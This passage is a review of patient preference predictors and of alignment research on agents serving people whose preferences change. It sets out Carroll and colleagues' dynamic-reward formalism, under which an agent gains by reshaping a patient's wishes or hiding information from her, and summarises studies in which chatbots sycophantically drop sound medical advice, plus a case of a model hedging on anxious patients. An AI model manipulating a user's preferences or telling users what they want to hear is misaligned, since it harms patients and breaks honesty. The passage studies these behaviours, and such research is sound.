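*Up close and personal* (BMJ, 2021) describes how a group of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists planned a predictor for resuscitation decisions. Resuscitation seemed a good place to start because the answer is yes or no, but the group soon had trouble deciding what the model should learn to predict. One candidate was code status, the order on whether staff should attempt resuscitation. Hospitals have plenty of these orders, but a model trained on them would predict what doctors write, which can differ from what patients want.

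Even when patients are asked directly, their answers can reflect false beliefs about treatment. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, analysed answers from 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. People who overestimated how many patients survive CPR were more likely to want it. Starke and colleagues drew their data from the same long-running survey, so their model has presumably learned to predict some wishes that rest on a mistake. A man who wants CPR because he thinks it nearly always works might change his mind after a short conversation with a doctor.

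The philosopher Ben Schwan asks whether a P4 should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the one that fits her values. They don't think doctors should withhold an intravenous drug just because a morbid fear of needles would have led the patient to refuse it. This is a sensible aim for surrogates, but it undermines the accuracy figures, because all the studies above score a model by whether it matches what people chose. A P4 that correctly discounted a fear of needles would be marked wrong. This aim also lets the model's designers decide which of a patient's choices reflect her values, and Ana might think her fear of machines did reflect hers.

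Earp and colleagues want the P4 to identify the wishes a patient held when she was last capable. They say it could be more up to date than a surrogate who hasn't seen her for months, because it could learn from her most recent messages. Marchegiani objects that fine-tuning strips out dates and circumstances. The model learns from last week's message and from one written ten years ago, with nothing to indicate which came later or whether either was a joke. This could do serious harm in Ana's case. If she wrote at length about refusing dialysis and then, most weeks, said only briefly that dialysis was going fine, the refusal might dominate the prediction even though she had abandoned it.

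The National University of Singapore is developing a P4 that, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, learns how a person's priorities, such as comfort and long life, shift from one situation to another. That is valuable, but a person can have different preferences for different situations without changing her mind. For example, someone may want CPR after a car crash but not when dying of cancer, and hold both views for thirty years.

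*Patient preference predictors revisited* also criticizes predictors for ignoring time, setting and relationships, using severe brain injury as its example. Doctors' view of the likely outcome can change considerably in the days after such an injury. A prediction made on Monday, when the patient was expected to recover, may no longer apply on Thursday if the prognosis has changed.

### How accurate a model is about the present wish

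A model's knowledge can go out of date just as a surrogate's can, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a decision has two options, a model is right about the patient's old wish with probability *a*, and the wish has since flipped with probability *c*. If the model's errors have nothing to do with who changes, its chance of being right about the present wish is:

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

For the prototype by Thiha and colleagues, *a* is 0.817. If a quarter of patients have changed their minds, its accuracy on current wishes is 0.817 × 0.75 + 0.183 × 0.25, or about 66%. Even a model that predicted the earlier wishes perfectly would reach only 75%, because a quarter of patients no longer hold them.

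| Accuracy on the old wish | 14% have changed | 25% have changed | 50% have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.6% (best Swiss model) | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| 81.7% (Thiha and colleagues) | 73% | 66% | 50% |
| 100% (a perfect model) | 86% | 75% | 50% |

The 14% comes from *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, an 18-month study in Granada. The other two rates are illustrations. Published estimates vary so much, and include so many slips, that no single value of *c* would suit every patient.

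When a quarter of patients have changed their minds, each extra point of accuracy about the old wish adds only half a point about the present one. Newer information can improve a prediction more than a better model does. The Swiss model, with 70.6% accuracy about the old wish, is about 66% accurate about the present one if only one patient in ten has changed their mind since the data were collected. The 81.7% model is also about 66% accurate if one in four has changed their mind. A surrogate who has kept up with the patient and is right 68% of the time would do slightly better than either.

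The weakest assumption is that a model's errors are unrelated to patients' changes of mind. If most people in a patient's position accept treatment, a model that leans towards the majority view would be wrong about a healthy woman who refuses it. If she later adapts to illness and wants treatment, the same prediction would match her present wish by accident. The model with 81.7% accuracy would be right about 93% of present wishes if every patient it was wrong about had changed her mind, and 57% if it was wrong only about patients who hadn't. Researchers can't tell where a real model lies between these extremes unless they ask the same patients more than once.

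How much this matters depends on when the patient's wishes changed. If Ana changed her mind while she still had capacity, everyone agrees that the later wish replaces the earlier one, so a model that predicts the earlier one is wrong. If her wishes changed after she lost capacity, Dworkin would say that the old wish still governs, so for him *a* would be the right measure of accuracy, provided it refers to the last wish she held while she had capacity. Dresser would give much more weight to her present wish.

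### Testing a predictor before and after incapacity

An unconscious patient cannot say whether a prediction of her wishes is right. Earp and colleagues admit that there may also be no record of what she wanted, that she may die without regaining capacity, and that if she does recover, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. They conclude that every method has this problem, including asking her family, and that it is fair to compare the methods on the same test.

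Most studies so far have put hypothetical questions to people in no immediate danger. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity. For example, researchers could interview several thousand older people every few months. Some would later have a stroke or develop severe dementia. Researchers would then test whether the model could predict each of these people's answers in their last interview, using only older information.

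This study would measure how accurately a predictor identifies its stated target, the last wish the patient held while still capable. It would also show how quickly predictions lose accuracy as information ages, because researchers could give the model information that was three months, one year or five years old. Asking some questions twice within a few days would help separate real changes from slips. The study would need many participants because only a few would lose capacity soon after an interview.

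Interviews after recovery would show whether patients' wishes changed after treatment. Suppose a woman says in March that she would never accept a ventilator, spends ten days on one in June after an emergency, and says in September that she would accept it again. A model that predicted her refusal would have been right about her wishes in March, but it would also have supported withholding a treatment she is now glad to have had. If many patients changed their minds in the same way, doctors would have good reason to give old refusals less weight when recovery is likely, at least when the patient had never experienced the treatment before refusing it.

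But patients who recover aren't representative. Those who died after a miserable month on a ventilator can't say they regret the treatment, and those who died because doctors withheld treatment they would have wanted can't object. Survivors' answers will therefore tend to make treatment look more welcome than it was. Their answers also depend on the question. A patient asked "What would you have wanted in June?" will try to reconstruct a memory, while one asked "What would you want if it happened again?" will express a new wish that the illness has helped to form. Neither answer shows what she wanted while she was unconscious, if she wanted anything.

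A patient with advanced dementia won't recover, so researchers can't interview her afterward. They could still compare a prediction with the last answers she gave while she had the capacity to decide, and separately record whether she seems to enjoy her days and whether she resists treatment. If her earlier answers and these observations support opposite decisions, a more accurate model of what she used to want won't resolve the conflict.

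## Formal models of an agent serving a person whose preferences change

An agent that acts for a patient over several months has to handle conflicts between the patient's old and new wishes. Even if its designers never discuss which should prevail, any score they train it to maximise has to reflect somebody's evaluation at a particular time. Most work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, has assumed that those evaluations stay the same.

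Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. Refusing would override her current instructions, but obeying would make her first request pointless. Worse, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied, but in a way that might have horrified her at the start.

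### The model in words and symbols

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent that makes a series of decisions. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function *R* that scores each step and stays the same throughout. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score.

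In a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the scoring can change. Carroll and colleagues define it by five items, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ⟩:

- *S* is the set of situations Ana could be in, such as on or off dialysis.
- Θ (theta) is the set of states of mind from which she might evaluate what happens.
- *A* is the set of things the agent can do.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* will change her situation from *s* to *s*′ and her state of mind from θ to θ′.
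- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score she gives that step when her state of mind is θ.

The agent's actions can therefore change Ana's state of mind as well as her treatment. She can also rate a month that she lives through in a different state of mind. Before starting dialysis, she can say how bad she expects the fourth month to be, and in the fourth month she can look back and rate the first.

Carroll and colleagues define a state of mind to include preferences and anything else that affects how someone evaluates an outcome, such as beliefs and emotions, because the methods that learn scores from people's behaviour can't reliably separate them. Ana has one value of θ when she is delirious, another when she misunderstands her prognosis and a third when she has adapted over three months, but the definition doesn't specify whether she has decision-making capacity in any of these states.

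If one policy is best no matter which of her possible states of mind Ana judges it from, the agent can follow it. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues write the objective as *U*(ξ), a single score for a whole history ξ of situations, states of mind and actions.

An ordinary MDP could treat Ana's state of mind as one more fact about the world and use one fixed reward function, which rates dialysis as bad before she adapts and good afterwards. Carroll and colleagues object that this either scores every month by how she feels that month, which is only one possible choice and needs defending, or leaves open how to score the months. It also omits her early opinion of the fourth month.

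They also prove that anyone who has already chosen an objective *U* can turn a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP by putting the whole history into the state and giving no reward until the end, when the reward is *U*(ξ). That may help a programmer, but it doesn't help anyone choose *U*. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a proposal by Klassen and others that also judges people's satisfaction over whole histories, not single outputs. The proposal leaves the same choice open whenever a person's evaluation changes partway through.

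### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's state of mind at that moment | The agent gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Every step by her state of mind at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the agent gains even more by changing her |
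| Initial reward | Every step by her state of mind at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown, or leave her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the state of mind she would have had then without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on that course, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | As in real time, but the agent must leave the development of her state of mind as it would have been | There may be little or nothing left for the agent to do |
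| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by her present state of mind | Influence that works at once still pays, and the agent can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one state of mind that the designers pick | The designers have to justify their pick |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could reach; none may rate the agent's policy below inaction | Inaction may be the only policy allowed |

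The UD in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that pass this test, the agent must pick one that it could not improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the agent may encourage either career.

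Maximising initial reward has a less obvious weakness, because an agent that ignores all later changes of mind seems to have no reason to cause any. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even though that life won't make him happy. An agent that maximised reward according to his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him at it after he came to hate it.

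Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods already resemble some of these objectives. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, and myopic reward if each reply counts as one. These comparisons are loose, since one method can fit two objectives, and Carroll and colleagues say they depend on simplifying assumptions.

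### Ana's four months

Suppose that Ana has not yet had any dialysis and that an agent can arrange either a month of dialysis (D) or a month without it (N), four times in a row. To keep the example simple, assume for now that she would survive either way. Her first month of dialysis turns her early self into an adapted self, who then persists whatever happens. The scores are invented:

| | A month of D | A month of N |
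|---|---|---|
| Early self | −2 | +1 |
| Adapted self | +3 | −1 |

**Judged by her initial self, N wins.** Four months without dialysis score 4, and four months with it score −8.

If we judge each month by her preferences during that month, dialysis (D) scores higher. She hates the first month and likes the other three, so the total is −2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 7. Without dialysis she never adapts, and the total is 4.

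**Her final self's ratings favor D by a larger margin.** After four months of dialysis, she is her adapted self, who rates every month at +3, including the first, for a total of 12. After four months without dialysis, she is still her early self, and the total is 4.

No mixture of D and N does better under any of these three rules.

The real-time result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Over *H* months, dialysis scores 3*H* − 5 and going without it scores *H*, so dialysis scores higher only when *H* is at least 3. An agent that plans two months ahead would leave Ana off dialysis, and one that plans three months ahead would start it, though she objects equally in both cases. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simplified cases with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. A real-time agent that looks far enough ahead will always cause the change if the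 person's long-run average score would be higher afterward.

Shortening an agent's planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent bad influence. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. An agent that considered only this afternoon might likewise encourage Ana to skip a session she was dreading. Even a one-step system can end up behaving like one that plans further ahead if developers repeatedly retrain it to predict long-term results, such as how long people keep watching.

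ParetoUD compares every policy with a default. If the default is N, the agent can't arrange even one month of dialysis, because the early self would lose three points for each month. If the default is D, the agent can't cancel even one month, because the adapted self would lose four points. The rule therefore permits only the default, whichever it is.

| Objective | Agent's choice if the default is N | Agent's choice if the default is D |
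|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | N | N |
| Real-time reward | D | D |
| Final reward | D | D |
| Myopic reward | N | N |
| Natural shifts reward | N | N for one month, then D |
| Constrained real-time reward | N | D |
| ParetoUD | N | D |
| Privileged reward | N or D, depending on the self the designers pick | The same |

The odd schedule under natural shifts reward shows how such a rule can go wrong. Ana would adapt after a month of dialysis, so if dialysis is the default, the rule uses her adapted preferences to score the second, third and fourth months, whatever the agent does. Delaying dialysis by a month then scores 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10, compared with 7 for starting at once. But if the agent delays it, Ana won't have adapted by the second month, and she would hate a month that the rule scored as good.

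Real-time reward has a different problem because it adds up scores from different selves as if they used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person has two possible states of mind and, in both, prefers that the agent leave her alone. Because she scores everything 20 points higher in one state, a real-time agent keeps her in it anyway. In medicine, such an agent could arrange for a patient to take a mood-lifting drug that she would refuse whether or not she was already taking it. People could also exaggerate their scores. If Ana's early self knew how the agent would use her scores, she could report −20 for dialysis instead of −2, and N would win. Her adapted self could then exaggerate in return.

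### In illness, no default is neutral

For many apps the default is fairly clear, because it is what would happen if nobody used the app. But Carroll and colleagues say that defaults can be hard to identify, and they call the default they chose in the clickbait example somewhat arbitrary.

In illness, the default depends on what other people have already arranged. While Ana is at home and has never had dialysis, she goes without it unless somebody acts. If she arrives at hospital in an emergency, doctors start dialysis unless they know of a refusal that applies. Three months later she is booked for dialysis three times a week, and the sessions continue unless somebody cancels them. If her two selves' scores stayed the same throughout, ParetoUD would forbid the agent to start dialysis while she was at home and to stop it once the clinic had booked her in, so the agent would keep whatever arrangement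 it found.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise ParetoUD on the grounds that inaction leaves people's evaluations unchanged and always passes the test, so the rule would often recommend it. The first claim is wrong about illness, since kidney failure can leave a patient exhausted, frightened or confused even if the agent does nothing. Inaction does always pass, because the test compares every policy with inaction. Kanwal and Tran are also right that the rule will often recommend it, at least when a patient's selves disagree as sharply as Ana's do. When the selves agree, the agent has more to do. If both want relief from cramps and the agent can arrange it, ParetoUD would not let the agent leave the cramps untreated.

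Assuming that Ana would survive also hides a large difference between the two defaults. Without dialysis she would probably die, so someone would have to score months she doesn't live to see. Suppose she would die after one month without dialysis. If her early self scores each lost month at zero, N still scores higher than D by her initial scores, 1 to −8. If she scores each one below −3, D scores higher. She can say in advance how bad she thinks it would be to lose those months, but if she dies, no later self can say whether she was right.

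### Directives, present wishes and the formulas

Initial reward resembles following an advance directive, because both use a person's earlier view to decide what happens later. But a directive applies only when the patient lacks capacity. An agent using initial reward would ignore Ana's current opinion even if she had capacity and was glad to be on dialysis after three months.

A directive also lists particular things for doctors to do or withhold, whereas an agent that maximises a score can raise it by any available means, including by influencing the patient herself. If hearing from contented dialysis patients might lead Ana to ask for treatment, an agent maximising her initial scores would gain by keeping their stories from her, which no directive authorises.

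Real-time reward can override the patient's present wishes. It starts dialysis in the first month although Ana refuses, because the three later months outweigh one bad one. An agent follows her present wishes more closely if it recalculates initial reward at every decision, treating her current self as the new "initial" self each time. Carroll and colleagues discuss this kind of replanning in an appendix. An agent that replanned monthly would leave Ana off dialysis for as long as she refused it. If an emergency then gave her a first month of dialysis, the agent would continue it because she now wanted it. In this example, following the old instruction and following the present wish use the same formula, and differ only in how often the agent updates the preferences it uses.

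Even with replanning, a high score doesn't mean the patient has consented. A capable patient may refuse a treatment that would score higher by her own numbers, and her doctors have to stop, but an agent that only maximises the score has no reason to. Unless somebody added a test of capacity, the agent would also follow Ana's scores as readily when she was delirious as when she was clear-headed.

The formulas fit least well after Ana's stroke. Dworkin would follow the last decision she made with capacity, which came from neither her initial self nor her present one. Privileged reward could use that decision, but only if the designers had already decided that Dworkin was right. Final reward has no counterpart in the law of consent. Using it would be like treating a capable patient against her will because she will be grateful later.

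### Identical numbers with different causes

The strongest argument against a purely mathematical answer comes from two more of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if his AI system shows him some, he will come to believe them and want more. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. If it nudges her anyway, she will feel energised and want it to do so in future, even when she is tired.

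Carroll and colleagues give both cases the same numbers. Beforehand, the person scores the intervention at −100 and being left alone at +10. Afterwards, the scores are +100 and −100, respectively. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. No formula that uses only these numbers can give both answers.

Ana's scores have the same problem. They could describe a woman who has learned to live with dialysis, or one whose agent wore down her resistance until she stopped objecting. Carroll and colleagues accept that a more detailed model could record the difference, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in a system that deals with every part of life. That seems too pessimistic for one medical decision, since a clinician can ask Ana why her wish changed and a model could store the answer.

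*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) presents an economic model that uses the cause of a preference change to decide which preferences to trust. The earlier ones seem the better guide if the change comes from giving in to temptation, and the later ones if it comes from becoming ill or having a child. This is a reasonable starting point, and it supports Ana's wish to continue. But "illness" is too broad a category to settle every case, since a wish that comes from delirium is also due to illness.

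### Weighing past and future selves

Philosophers worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses the theory that a person should act on what she cares about now and the theory that she should do what is best for her over her whole life. Carroll and colleagues compare the first to initial reward, perhaps with replanning, and think the second is too vague to formalize.

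Parfit also imagines a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her never to revoke it, even if he changes his mind. She would be in much the same position as Ana's surrogate, except that the older nobleman could still argue with her.

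Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks which values should guide a decision when a person's values change, and notes that a terminal or chronic diagnosis can change them without her choosing it. Two of the book's invented cases show why a person can't always decide by asking what she will think afterwards. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Ana can't decide this way either, because after four months she will approve of whichever course she took.

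Some proposals still rely on hindsight. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein suggested judging a nudge, which steers people's choices without removing any options, by whether the people nudged would be glad of it afterwards if they were thinking clearly. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a government that nudges someone who is happily childless into adopting. The new parent loves the child and is glad, so the nudge passes the test, but only because it changed what the parent valued. An agent would also pass the test whether it steered Ana towards dialysis or away from it.

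Kanwal and Tran's proposal has a similar gap. They would let an agent improve a person's well-being only within certain limits. One is that she must not be too dissatisfied at the end with how things went, which rules out neither course in Ana's case. A more useful limit restricts how much conflict an agent may cause between four kinds of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. This would count against an agent that helped Ana skip every session she dreaded while she still wanted to see her son grow older.

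Pettigrew finds that the simple version of the obvious repair, asking people both before and after their preferences change, still fails in some cases. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's own condition uses a person's "global" utilities at both times, which already give some weight to what she values at other times. They describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of that condition.

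For people making their own decisions, Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* recommends a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post about the book, compares a person to a corporate entity made up of selves with different values. Suppose Ana's early self gets weight *w* and her adapted self gets 1 − *w*. Over four months, the two courses score:

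- **D:** −8*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 20*w*
- **N:** 4*w* − 4(1 − *w*) = 8*w* − 4

Dialysis wins unless the early self has more than four-sevenths of the weight, or about 57%. With equal weights, it wins 2 to 0. Someone who thinks Ana should refuse can therefore say how much more weight her early self would need.

But the result depends on how the two selves' scores are compared. If the early self felt twice as strongly, her scores would be −4 and +2, and with equal weights N would win by 2 to −2. Nobody can directly check whether a 2 from one self means as much as a 2 from the other. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem. One rule he considers there, the zero-one rule, sets each self's worst option at 0 and best at 1. For Ana, that would produce a tie at equal weights and discard any information about how strongly each self feels.

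Carroll and colleagues point out that weights can also make plans unstable. Suppose Ana always gives 60% of the weight to her current self. Before starting dialysis, she works out that if doctors ever give her a month of it in an emergency, she should stop afterwards. Once that month has passed, her adapted self gets 60% of the weight, and under the same rule she should continue. An agent that had promised to carry out her plan would have to break either the promise or the rule.

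Pettigrew thinks that if a past self made a sacrifice that benefits the present self, it is at least permissible, and sometimes required, to give the past self's values some weight. Ana's early self went through the worst month of dialysis, and her adapted self enjoys the result. But doctors started dialysis while she was too ill to take part in the decision, so it isn't clear that she sacrificed anything in the relevant sense. And even if her early self does have a claim on her present self, it would be strange to honour it by giving up the benefit she suffered for.

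A weighted average is also a theory of how Ana should choose for herself, and that doesn't entitle an agent to choose for her the same way. Pettigrew (2021) says in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. While Ana has capacity, she can set her own weights or ignore them.

### Whether to maximise preferences at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether designers should treat a person's preferences as the target. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and do so differently in different contexts. A reward function leaves out those reasons. It also assumes that a person can rank every option, although some values may have no common measure. Ana might be unable to say how many months of independence are worth a month with her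 son, and an agent that put a number on it would be inventing a preference for her.

They also argue that once someone's preferences change, it is unclear what it would mean to match them. They think a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. If a good human assistant remembered Ana's refusal and now heard her looking forward to Thursday's session, she would ask Ana whether the old instruction still stood, rather than calculate a total.

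While Ana has capacity, this works better than any of the eight formulas, because medicine already has an agreed standard, which is to follow her informed and voluntary decision. It helps less after her stroke, because people disagree about what a good surrogate should do then, so the agent has no agreed standard to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say their broad survey is not meant to prove any one claim decisively.

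Each example that Carroll and colleagues give against the eight objectives proves that an objective can fail, but not that it will often fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly how each self would score everything. They think this strengthens their point, since the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. A real agent would also have to work out whether the person had changed at all.

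### Telling a change from noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how hard that is. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and life years to be gained. Each session had 60 of these choices, with six scenarios shown twice in different layouts so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

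On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated scenario 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. These rates combine repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so they don't distinguish slips from lasting changes.

The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). But a model fitted to 60 choices will vary a little even if the person hasn't changed, and more if they answer erratically. People with inconsistent answers tended to have inconsistent models. Of the 404 people, 153 were in the less stable half on both measures and 147 were in the more stable half on both.

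Prediction errors over time give better evidence of change. For the people who were less stable on both measures, a model trained on one session usually made more errors on sessions further from it in time. Constant carelessness would have produced a high but level error rate, so the rise suggests that some people's views were changing, though they may also have become more careless as the study went on.

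The more stable participants also changed, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out what they really thought, or may have got tired and taken a short cut. An AI system should follow their later answers in the first case and prefer their earlier ones in the second, but the choices look the same in both cases.

The existing technical remedies can have opposite effects. Some methods give more weight to a person's latest choices, which is suitable when preferences have really changed. Others limit the effect of unusual answers, which is suitable when those answers are noise. If Ana's last three answers differed from the previous thirty, a method of the first kind might give them the most weight, while one of the second kind might largely discount them.

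A model can try to estimate which is happening. Suppose Ana has said for months that she wants to continue, there is a 2% chance that her underlying preference has changed since she was last asked, and one answer in ten is a slip. If she now says "stop", the probability that she has really changed is:

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

If she says "stop" a second time, the probability rises to about 62%, and after a third time to about 94%, assuming that her preference doesn't change between these answers. Asking again is therefore very informative, but only if the slips are independent. Three requests to stop during one painful week may all have the same cause, in which case counting them separately would greatly overstate the probability. Even at 16%, the agent would not be entitled to ignore her while she has capacity.

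The kidney study was about other people's treatment and lasted days rather than months, so its percentages don't show how often patients change their minds about their own care. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of its authors, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, though the results don't favor predicting preferences from choices alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices can't show why a person changed, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

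## How an AI adviser can alter the wishes it is meant to follow

If Ana's assistant asks why she now wants to stop dialysis, her answer may show whether she has really changed her mind, but the conversation can also change it. An assistant trained to maximise a patient's satisfaction may have an incentive to influence her. Even without that incentive, an assistant can influence her through the treatments it mentions, how it words a risk, how readily it agrees with her, its reminders of what she once said, and how confidently it predicts her choice to her family.

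### Options and risks

Patients rarely ask for a treatment they have never heard of. A man with failing kidneys might ask an assistant about dialysis and read only about sessions at a clinic, never learning that some people do it at home. If he refuses because he can't face the clinic three days a week, his refusal will look like a settled preference against dialysis.

Chatbots often determine which options are discussed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, analysed 1,192 exchanges between patients and a chatbot at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. Patients mentioned general medication in 11.4% of exchanges and tests in 8.5%, while the chatbot brought up each in more than 58% of its replies. When it discussed tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers make their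 models cautious about drugs partly to avoid liability, whereas patients and the health system bear the cost of unnecessary tests.

They then sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time, but for medication the rate ranged from 10% to 56%. Some of that spread comes from the scoring, which counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations. Even so, a patient's first impression of her options seems to depend partly on which company's model she uses.

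An assistant can influence a patient's choice by how it words a risk, even when every fact is right. It can say that 90 in 100 patients survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die from it. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a treatment more when they read about survival than when they read about deaths. Checking the assistant's facts wouldn't reveal this influence.

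The patient's own wording can also change the advice she gets. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three chatbots on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that surgeons may treat or just monitor. No chatbot hedged when the prompt described the patient in the third person, but Claude declined to commit in 13 of the 67 cases when the patient spoke for herself and said she was anxious about treatment. All three also recommended clipping, an open operation, much less often when the patient spoke in the first person. A frightened patient and her doctor could therefore get different answers about the same scan.

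### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In a simulated conversation from *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), a parent wanted acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy baby who spat up after feeds. Claude Sonnet 5 explained that the medicine wouldn't help and could raise the risk of infection. The parent reported no new symptoms but repeated that medicine was the only thing they could manage. The model then offered to write the prescription.

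The October 2026 study used 450 cases built from clinical guidelines and reference material, split equally between older people, children and animals. Each case had a recommended action and an inferior one. A second language model played the person asking for advice, for up to five turns. Each case was run in 13 versions, which varied what the person wanted and how they said it but kept the medical facts the same. In the neutral version, the person asked follow-up questions without favouring any option. A third model judged when the advice first became inappropriate.

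In 112 of the cases about older people, the patient could plausibly have asked for advice themselves. The researchers ran each of these cases twice, once with the patient and once with the patient's adult child speaking. They counted only cases in which the model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate. The table shows how often the advice had become inappropriate by turn five, averaged over seven models.

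| Speaker | Neutral conversation | Speaker favours the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 14.5% | 45.3% |
| Adult child | 15.2% | 44.7% |

When the patient favoured the inferior option, 6.4% of first replies were inappropriate, but as the patient persisted, the figure rose to 23.8% by the second turn. The effect also varied by model. The patient's preference raised the rate of inappropriate replies by about 3 percentage points for Muse Spark 1.3 and about 50 for Claude Sonnet 5.

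Whether the patient or the adult child was speaking made almost no difference. That is a problem for substituted judgment, which depends on what the patient would want. When the adult child favoured the inferior option, models asked about the patient's wishes, or suggested checking them, in only about 14% of the replies examined. A son worn out by driving his mother to dialysis could therefore be advised to follow his own preference about her care.

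In the cases about children, it helped a little when the researchers added an instruction to put the patient first and said that a warning doesn't make an inappropriate treatment acceptable. Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate fell from 64.8% to 48.4%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 37.3% to 34.5%, a difference that could be chance.

The true effect of the patient's preference is probably smaller than the table suggests. Two medical trainees reviewed 30 pairs of conversations, each with one neutral conversation and one in which the patient preferred the inferior option. The researchers had deliberately chosen neutral conversations that the automatic judge had passed, but each trainee found inappropriate advice in eight of the 30. The trainees' failure rates for the other 30 were similar to the judge's, so the gap was 17 to 20 points by their ratings, compared with 47 by the judge's. Because of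 how the neutral conversations were chosen, the sample isn't representative, but it does show that the judge misses failures in such conversations, so the 14.5% is probably too low.

Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) used a different method and also found sycophancy. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, they put scripted questions about 30 cancer treatments to 14 models. When the questions promoted an unproven treatment or cast doubt on a proven one, 14.4% of conversations were unsafe, compared with 5.1% when the questions promoted a proven treatment or cast doubt on an unproven one. But the script ended by asking for promotional text for a blog, and 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure involved writing such text, so the 14.4% figure is weaker evidence about personal advice than it first appears.

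Longer conversations were safer in this study. Models gave unsafe answers in 5.2% of cases when all five questions came in one conversation, and in 14.7% when each question came separately. The results probably differ from those of Mishra and colleagues because the extra turns had different content. In the cancer script, the extra turns gave models useful context. For example, when a model was thanked for recommending a treatment, the earlier turns showed that it had never done so. Mishra and colleagues' simulated users answered each objection and repeated the request.

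Neither study measured whether agreement changes anyone's wishes, since real patients took no part. Both also concern requests that are medically worse by an outside standard, and refusing dialysis isn't necessarily worse by such a standard. The assistant should correct Ana if she says that dialysis would stop her ever travelling again, but it should accept her decision if she understands her options and still refuses. A model trained simply to resist its users might argue with patients who are entitled to refuse treatment.

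### Values that models acknowledge but barely use

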